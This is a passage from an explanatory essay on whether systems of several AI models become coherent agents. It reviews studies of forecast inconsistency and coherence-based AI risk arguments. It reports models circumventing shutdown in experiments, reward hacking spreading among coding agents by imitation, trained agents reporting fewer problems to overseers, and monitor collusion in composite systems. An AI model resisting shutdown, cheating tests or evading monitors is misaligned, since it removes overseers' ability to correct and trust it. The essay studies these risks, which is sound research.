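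The system could avoid the problem by asking both models both questions and averaging the answers, which would give each candidate 50%. An average of consistent forecasts is always consistent. But with four models this takes four times as many calls, and the point of using specialists is to avoid the extra calls.

To measure an inconsistency, Kotawala calculates the distance from the system's answers to the nearest consistent ones. For the two 60% forecasts, the nearest consistent answers are 50% and 50%, and the distance is

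√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

If a bookie trades one $1 ticket on each of *m* questions, the guaranteed loss is at most √*m* times this distance. Here the bound is √2 × 0.14, or the same 20 cents.

Moving to the nearest consistent answers also makes the forecasts more accurate, as averaging did for the spouses' forecasts of rain. A designer therefore has a reason to do it even if there is no bookie. If the true probabilities obey the links, the total squared error falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.02 here.

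### How often the models conflict

Kotawala took 469 sets of linked questions from the prediction market Polymarket and from a collection that other researchers had built to test forecasters' consistency. Kotawala randomly assigned each set's questions among Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, and did this four times, which gave 1,876 cases. Kotawala had already adjusted each model's answers to be consistent across the whole set, so any remaining contradiction came from mixing the models.

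| Type of link | Constraint | Share of cases that were inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| Negation | Exactly one of two statements is true | 66% |
| Disjunction | A third statement is true if at least one of two others is | 43% |
| Conjunction | A third statement is true if both of two others are | 33% |

The differences partly reflect how tightly each link constrains the probabilities. If two statements have probabilities of 60% and 70%, the probability that both are true can be anything from 30% to 60%, but the probabilities in a partition must add up to exactly 100%. The figure for negations also understates how often different models conflict, because random assignment gives both questions to the same model a quarter of the time, and a conflict is possible only in the other 75% or so of cases.

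With more capable models, the errors were smaller but the answers contradicted one another just as often. Kotawala repeated the partition test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning turned off), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The combined answers were inconsistent in 97.8% of cases, but the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

Differences between the models explain only part of the problem. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 filled all the roles, the average distance was still 22% to 60% of the distance with four different models, depending on the type of link. Turning off random sampling did not remove the conflicts either, and it made those between negations larger. A developer therefore can't make a system coherent just by using copies of one model.

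How much inconsistent probabilities reduce the payoff depends heavily on what the system does with its answers. Kotawala used 1,770 cases with known outcomes and assumed that the system divided its stake among the outcomes in proportion to their stated probabilities. Correcting the answers first would have raised the logarithm of the payoff by 0.115 on average, equivalent to a payoff about 12% higher. If the betting rule itself made the probabilities consistent, the correction added less than 1%. For partitions alone, the gain in the logarithm was 0.60 with the original models but only 0.107 with the more capable ones, and the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. No bookie took part, so these figures measure losses from worse forecasts.

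### What removes the contradictions

One partition split the question of which kind of American AI startup would have the largest stock market debut in 2026 into four categories. Each category went to a different model as a yes-or-no question. The models gave probabilities of 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, which add up to 250%. None of the models had the information that the four categories covered every possibility.

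Kotawala tried several remedies on partitions like this one. The starting distances in the table differ because the tests used different sets of questions and models.

| Remedy | Average distance before | Average distance after | Calls to the specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let each model search the web | 0.260 | 0.283 | No change |
| Show each model all the outcomes | 0.235 | 0.090 | No change |
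| Also tell them the total must be 100% | 0.235 | 0.081 | No change |
| Have another model combine the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 | No change, plus one call to the combining model |
| Put Claude Haiku 4.5 in charge as planner | 0.235 | 0.009 | 4.7 times as many |
| Put GPT-5.5 in charge as planner | 0.235 | 0 | 7 times as many |
| Correct the answers by arithmetic | 0.214 | 0 | No change |

Searching the web gave each model more evidence for its own outcome. On a question about the world's population in 2027, each model found recent estimates near its own bracket and gave that bracket a probability of about 70%, so the total rose to 222%. Showing the models the alternatives helped much more, but also telling them that the probabilities had to add up to 100% made no statistically significant further difference.

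Letting the models see one another's answers didn't make those answers consistent either. In a test on 20 partitions, Kotawala showed each model the full list of outcomes, the required total and the other models' earlier answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but every partition remained inconsistent, possibly because each model revised its answer alone. If the two election forecasters each learned of the other's 60% and dropped to 40%, their total would go from 120% to 80%.

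The planners could question the specialists repeatedly and then submit the whole forecast themselves. With GPT-5.5 reasoning as planner, all 100 forecasts were consistent, even when its instructions did not mention coherence. The system became coherent because one component chose all the numbers. This required neither an exploiter nor a contract, so it is a simpler way to make a whole system coherent than the one Wentworth and Lorell describe. But the test covered only beliefs about small sets of outcomes, and it didn't show whether a planner would be equally consistent over a long project.

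The arithmetic correction takes less computing time, about a millisecond. For the startup question, it subtracts 37.5 percentage points from each answer, leaving 1.5%, 35.5%, 29.5% and 33.5%. But someone must first specify which questions are linked. That is easy if the models fill in a form with labeled fields. If they exchange long messages in ordinary language, the program would have to identify the links, a problem Kotawala leaves open.

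Most of these tests simulated how a system might divide its questions, so the percentages don't show how often deployed systems contradict themselves. In a small test closer to real use, Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned each question in 20 partitions to a specialist and wrote the instructions, but did not set the final numbers. The average distance was 0.113, compared with 0.231 under random assignment, but all 20 forecasts were inconsistent.

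### Whether single models are coherent

Kotawala adjusted each model's answers before combining them, so those experiments do not show how coherent a single model is. Other researchers' conclusions on that question differ depending on what they asked the models to do.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies or saving lives in different countries. They fitted one utility ranking for each model and topic. These rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices held out for testing, so by this standard the models were close to coherent.

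They then tested whether the rankings worked as goals. They asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the texts. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51% of the comparisons with texts written for one it ranked low, which is no better than chance. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 77% of comparisons with texts written without one, so the models were able to do better work. A utility function can therefore fit a model's choices between outcomes without predicting what the model will work toward.

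A model's choices may contain a pattern that a single ranking misses. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), seven models repeatedly compared pairs of jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes and people in danger from a runaway car. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found more inconsistency than any single ranking with random errors would produce, even after controlling for wording and option order.

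A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, as if the model used different rankings for different answers. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts". If this description is right, a single model can also be a composite system, whose cycles arise in the same way as those of Ana, Ben and Chloe. But the evidence covers only behavior, and the researchers don't claim to have found separate rankings inside the models. The number of rankings needed varied by task. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but about three were needed to describe its taste in jokes.

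Exact sums of money are a harder test than rankings. Suppose a model judges that a traveler would pay up to $300 for one flight and $400 for another. If both cost $250, the second should remain the better deal until its price rises by $100. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described people's tastes to six models and asked how much each person would pay for an option and what price change would make two options equally good. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that a single utility function in dollars fitted all its answers.

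After fitting the best utility function, the typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking clearly favored opposite choices. The models were judging on behalf of someone else, so the results don't show what the models themselves prefer. People are also inconsistent when they state how much they would pay, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether the models were less consistent than people.

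A model can also be inconsistent over time, like the bettor who changed their mind about the Mars rover. Suppose a weather model gives rain tomorrow a 50% chance. It gives equal chances to a red sky and a clear sky in the morning, and would raise its rain forecast to 80% after a red sky or lower it to 40% after a clear one. The average of those two forecasts is 60%, but today's forecast is 50%. As in the rover example, a bookie can exploit this with bets that are fair according to the model's probabilities at the time of each bet. On a $1 ticket for rain, the model is certain to lose 10 cents, the gap between today's price and tomorrow's average price.

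Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated how much a bookie can extract in this way if nobody may risk more than they can pay. The largest certain loss, as a share of the model's wealth, is

*D* / (1 + *D*)

where *D* measures the gap between the current forecast and the average future one. Here *D* is 0.1, so the limit is about 9%. Since *D* can't exceed 1, even the most incoherent model can't lose more than half its wealth for certain in one such series of trades. Reason and colleagues also found that incoherence changed which data their models chose to collect, but that accuracy mattered more for how much those changes cost.

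### Training several models for one result

These experiments put no lasting pressure on a model to stop contradicting itself or the other models. Training can apply that pressure, and since 2025 several groups have trained systems of language models based on the result the models produce together.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organization. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, who share files and talk through a message board. Every copy receives the same reward for the group's result, with no estimate of what each contributed. During training, the organization's average score on 16 tests it was not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of runs in which copies reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

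Other methods try to reward each component for its own contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that credits each agent with the difference it made to the joint reward. *Optimas* (2025) trains a separate reward function for each component so that, of two outputs, the one that is better for the whole system also gets the higher reward.

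Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, reward useful messages directly, because it is hard to tell from the final result whether any one message helped. They measure how surprising the correct answer would be to each agent, given its evidence, and add this up over the team. Suppose there are two agents, and the correct answer has a probability of 25% given the evidence each one has. That is 2 bits of surprise per agent, or 4 bits for the team. If a message raises the probability for one agent to 50%, that agent's surprise falls to 1 bit and the team's total falls to 3.

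These methods put pressure on the whole system, but the reported results mainly measure how well the teams perform. No one appears to have tested whether this kind of training makes a team's combined beliefs or preferences more coherent. It should do so only where contradictions lower the reward. A team scored on the accuracy of linked probabilities has a much stronger reason to be consistent than a team that submits one mathematical proof, whose members may disagree about which approach is most promising and lose only some effort. Rewarding agents for sharing evidence may also help, since agents with the same evidence have less to disagree about.

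The organization in *Avalon-M1* resembles a body in which selection acts on the whole, because its members share the same weights and have no separate rewards to compete for. This removes one source of conflict, but Kotawala's test with a single model shows that copies can still contradict one another. Training on a shared result can also change the whole in ways the reward doesn't measure. Zarov and colleagues found that their agents kept refusing to take harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to their human overseers.

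### Behavior that spreads by imitation

Models that work together can also become more alike by copying one another, without any trade, contract or further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs to solve problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed it, or report the fault.

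Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could see what its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

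Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

Agents may have taken the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, but they may also have copied it because it showed them how to pass a test that every honest program had failed. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so imitation alone would not make a team that included such a model uniform.

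Imitation can make a group of models easier to predict without making the group coherent. If two models answer the same question and one copies the other, they no longer contradict each other. But models that divide up a task usually answer different questions, and copying can then create a contradiction. For example, if one model gives the Republican a 60% chance of winning and the model forecasting the Democrat's chances copies that number, the two probabilities add up to 120%.

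## How far AI risk arguments based on coherence reach

AI models that contradict one another can still do harm together, but one influential argument about the dangers of AI depends on coherence. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates it with a robot that wants only to play chess. A robot plays no more chess once someone has switched it off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also copy itself onto other machines and take other people's resources, because more resources mean more chess. The argument has three steps:

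- A sufficiently capable system avoids exploitation.
- A system that avoids exploitation maximizes expected utility.
- For most goals it could have, a system that maximizes expected utility seeks resources and resists shutdown.

Omohundro expects those who exploit an AI system's mistakes to push it toward coherence, as competitors do to businesses and organisms. Competitors punish only the mistakes they can exploit now. An AI system that can redesign itself would also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and remove them if that didn't take too many resources.

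In Yudkowsky's version, set out in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the pressure to be coherent can come from several sources. An agent that pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up where it started may notice the waste. If it doesn't, its programmers may, or training may reward it for stopping. Yudkowsky concludes that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in a highly optimized system, because the system could easily remove any that they can spot in advance. He allows for exceptions, such as an incoherence that never leaves the system worse off, or a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and can't redesign itself or build other agents.

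### Which system the argument is about

All three steps refer to "a system", but in a composite system they may be true of different things:

| Claim | What "a system" has to mean |
|---|---|
| Capable systems avoid exploitation | Whatever bears the losses and can change how it decides |
| Systems that avoid exploitation maximize expected utility | Whatever decides on all the trades, using one set of preferences |
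| Most utility maximizers seek resources and resist shutdown | Whatever has a goal and the power to act on it |

The argument from coherence to AI risk works only if a single entity meets all of its conditions. Wentworth's pizza committee doesn't, because vetoes protect the committee as a whole from exploitation, but only its individual members have utility functions. Omohundro recognized that conflict between "local rationalities" often makes a collective agent irrational, but he expected such agents to have ways of becoming rational.

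### Objections that apply even to a single agent

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley rejects the inference that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation, since an agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid sure losses. The philosopher Adam Bales also argued in 2023 that this inference fails, but he thought that working out why was useful for modeling advanced AI.

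In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects instead that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that lies on the ground twitching maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So even if advanced AI systems maximize expected utility, it doesn't follow that they will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

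Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. The relevant test is whether a system's behavior fits the preferences it actually has. Suppose an assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that you will go only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you had for $5. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the assistant wants you to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change. Grace expects it to end up with a more consistent version of those wants, which it would pursue with less waste, rather than a new preference for odd sequences of purchases.

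Grace's other examples are composite systems. Two couples sit in parked cars, one because they like it there and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. An observer sees no difference, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. Their disagreement is a good reason to expect change, but not to expect a single utility function, since they could take turns.

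Ngo objected that Grace still hadn't explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. He compared utility to health points in video games. Such a score might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but they couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. One reader answered that a score that helped doctors set priorities would still be a big step forward.

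It remains unclear how strong the pressure toward coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions an incoherent agent must meet before it will reform itself. It must be able to detect the problem, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, want to fix it because of the loss, and be able to change its own preferences. In a composite system, different components may meet different conditions, as in a committee where only the agenda setter sees the problem.

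Critics also dispute the claim that most goals would lead an agent to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying switched on can serve one of an agent's goals and harm another. An agent that also cares about people's welfare might accept shutdown if carrying on would lead to catastrophe. Some mathematical arguments assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to another well-known set of results, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, partly because what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

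Experiments have found some resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that nothing terrible would have happened if the models had carried on, and that other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. These results show that models will sometimes put a task ahead of a shutdown, but a wish to finish the task would explain this as well as a stable desire to survive would.

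### Three models and an off switch

Suppose an operator is about to shut down a system of three AI models that share a pool of computing time. The research model is in the middle of a long project and would gain the equivalent of 10 hours of computing time if the three models blocked the shutdown. The translation and scheduling models have nearly finished their work, and each would lose the equivalent of 4 hours to the effort of blocking it.

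| How the models decide | Do they block the shutdown? |
|---|---|
| They have merged, with equal weights | Yes, because 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 |
| They vote, and a majority wins | No, by two votes to one |
| All must agree to block it | No, two models object |
| All must agree, and they can pay each other | Yes, if the research model pays the others 4.5 hours each |
| Any of them can block it alone | Yes, the research model does |

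If the whole becomes coherent, as in the first row, the risk argument applies to the whole. The merged system can use all its components' capabilities, although most of the components prefer that it not resist shutdown. Its preferences depend on the weights given to the components. If the research model had a weight of 1/4 and the others 3/8 each, the total would be 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the merged system would allow the shutdown. A merged system may also accept the loss of one component if the rest can do the same work.

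If only the components are coherent, the argument applies to the research model's goals and to its power. In the last row, the research model needs nobody's consent, so adding two harmless models to the system makes no difference. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the voting rule, whether the models can make deals, and what happens by default. If the system stays on unless all three models agree to a shutdown, the research model can keep it on by vetoing the shutdown.

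If neither the whole system nor its components become coherent, they may block a shutdown one day and allow one the next, and the coherence argument doesn't predict what they will do. Such a system could still be dangerous, for example if it runs a power station and blocks a shutdown during an emergency.

### Services, firms and markets

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. These services could even develop new AI. Drexler argued that a collection of them needn't behave like one agent that maximizes utility.

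The risk argument applies only weakly to this kind of service. A translation service that has to finish a document by 5 p.m. and spend no more than $20 would gain little from another million dollars or from running until midnight. Customers will replace a service that wastes their money, but that pressure makes the service better at translating without giving it wider goals.

A single planner that combines the services can make the whole system's answers consistent, as in Kotawala's tests. If the planner has an open-ended goal, such as earning as much as possible for a company, and can use any service, the coherence argument applies to the planner and all those services together. Drexler's proposal therefore offers protection only if the planner's tasks are also bounded.

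Firms and markets differ in a similar way. A firm's owners bear its losses and can replace a manager whose decisions contradict one another. Grace imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives, expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next. Its owners have an obvious reason to settle on one executive. Nobody owns or controls a market, so nobody can make it coherent. A market can still do damage that none of its traders wants. If fishing boats compete for the same stock, each may catch as much as it can until no fish are left, and stopping one boat only leaves more for the others.

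Researchers who study groups of AI agents have begun to treat such harms as a separate subject. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents can miscoordinate even if they all have the same goal, while conflict requires only that their goals differ. Collusion is closest to the case in which the whole group becomes coherent, since the agents act together against the people who relied on them to compete or to check one another. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through teams of agents by imitation, which shows that harm can arise without a common goal or a bargain.

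A single coherent agent may also turn itself into a composite system. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that an agent can protect its goals by making copies of itself and dispersing them, so that losing one does less harm. Each copy would usually still want to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. An operator would then achieve very little by shutting down one copy.

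### Agents that don't care when they are shut down

Thornley wants to prevent AI systems from resisting shutdown even if their other goals turn out to be wrong. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training them to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making seven paperclips to making six if it would be shut down at noon either way. But it would have no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight, however many paperclips either produced. If it had to choose between them, it would pick at random.

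An agent that tossed a coin over whether to resist shutdown would be alarming. Thornley's answer is that real agents can only change the odds of an early shutdown, and that an agent with no preference about when it is shut down won't pay to change them. In his example, an agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting uses up resources that would have made one:

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
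|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the outcomes in each column separately. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip in both columns, so it allows the shutdown. Thornley acknowledges exceptions, such as when the agent would take its own successful resistance as a sign that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. He expects it to put very little effort into resisting in such cases.

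These preferences are strongly incomplete, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts could undermine them. Suppose the agent faces one of two situations, with equal probability. In the first, it is due for an early shutdown with six paperclips and can switch to a late shutdown with ten. In the second, it is due for a late shutdown with ten paperclips and can switch to an early shutdown with seven. If it decides at random whether to switch, it has a 50% chance of a late shutdown, a 25% chance of an early shutdown with six paperclips, and a 25% chance of an early shutdown with seven. If it always switches, the chance of a late shutdown is still 50%, but every early shutdown comes with seven paperclips.

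The agent therefore gains by adopting a fixed rule. But under this rule, it prefers an early shutdown with seven paperclips to a late one with ten, and a late one with ten to an early one with six. If the agent keeps this ranking permanently, it has a reason to resist early shutdown whenever that would leave it with only six paperclips.

Thornley replies that an agent can make a plan and stick to it without completing its preferences. In this example, it can follow the rule because doing so leaves the chance of an early shutdown unchanged, and go back to having no preference afterward. Gustafsson would call this irrational, but Thornley only needs the behavior to be possible and to result from training. This is a good answer for one agent but a less complete one for a composite system, because other components may have their own reasons to keep a model running even if the model doesn't care.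 Thornley does consider agents that his agent might build. He argues that copies would share its indifference to the time of shutdown, and that building a different kind of agent would be difficult and easier for people to notice, but this doesn't cover components built by somebody else.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen and colleagues tested the idea on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They rewarded the models for doing a task well, but reduced the reward each time a model chose the same run length again. Before training, Qwen gave the longer run an average probability of 99.5%, and Llama gave it 78.9%. After training, both averages were within two percentage points of 50%, and the models still picked the better result for each length.

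The researchers then gave the models a kind of question they hadn't trained on. In one example, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a speech that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a speech that scores 9. It can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the speech would then score one point less in either case. Thornley's agent would refuse, even though the change raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5.

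| | Average probability of interfering, before and after training | Questions on which interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training clearly carried over to new questions. But if the models chose at random according to these probabilities, they would still interfere about a quarter of the time. Each question also had a single choice from a short list, so the test doesn't show whether incomplete preferences would survive in an agent that makes long plans and could gain by revising them.

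Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's training method makes agents perform worse. Suppose a game contains one coin if it ends on time and 100 if the agent presses a button to extend it. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 100. An agent trained in Thornley's way presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and doubts that the danger is well enough established to justify it. Cullen and colleagues accept that their agents give up coins in such games, and measure usefulness by how well an agent does for a run of a given length. The loss is a real drawback for anyone who wants an agent to choose how long to work, but it matters less for tasks where people set the deadline.

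Other researchers also see incomplete preferences as a safety feature. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a separate part of every action and requires an agent's preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about everything else.

### Consistent and erratic mistakes

If capable AI systems do go wrong, they may pursue the wrong goal consistently or behave erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which is more likely by giving models the same questions many times. They divided each model's errors into two parts:

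error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how much the answers differ. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

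The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors due to variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

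*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. RobertM adds that a model can score as highly incoherent while making almost no errors, if the few it makes are random. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the "Hot Mess" paper's conclusion. In a reply to RobertM, the researchers' side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

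The measure is also a poor test of whether a system can be money-pumped. Ana, Ben and Chloe vote the same way every time the travel agent makes the same three offers, so they would be perfectly consistent while losing $90. A utility maximizer whose skills vary from one attempt to the next could score as highly incoherent. The results are better evidence about how models fail at long tasks than about whether they have utility functions. The models tested were released in the first half of 2025 or earlier and are much less capable than current ones.

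Hägele and colleagues report one finding that bears directly on composite systems. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. Suppose a model's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 4, so that variance makes up 80% of its error. Averaging the answers of eight copies cuts the variance to 0.5, which is a third of the new total of 1.5. The group makes smaller errors than one copy would, but most of the remaining error is bias they all share. Averaging works only if the copies can combine their answers before any of them acts, because it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

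### Whether a composite system is safer

People who think a composite system is safer can point out that components that disagree waste effort undoing each other's work, so the system makes little progress toward any goal. Components can also monitor one another. If each of three monitoring models misses 10% of sabotage attempts, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attempts will get past all three. And if every component has to approve a dangerous action, a single component with good values can stop it.

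The opposing view is that these advantages may not last. Monitors built from the same model may miss the same attempts, in which case adding more of them doesn't help. Components can make deals, as the research model did when it traded for the others' consent. The strongest component may find it easier to take control from the rest than to keep bargaining with them. A system can also be dangerous without one overall goal. A reader of RobertM's critique compared humans to ants living next to a much more capable creature. In this comparison, the creature will have opinions about how things should be, and the ants' opinions will soon stop mattering, even if the creature's projects don't form a coherent whole.

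Both sides can be right about different systems. Disagreement between components limits what they can do together, so it protects most against plans that need many of them to cooperate for a long time, and hardly at all against harm that one component can do alone. To prevent such harm, an operator has to limit what each component can do and be able to switch any of them off without the others' consent.
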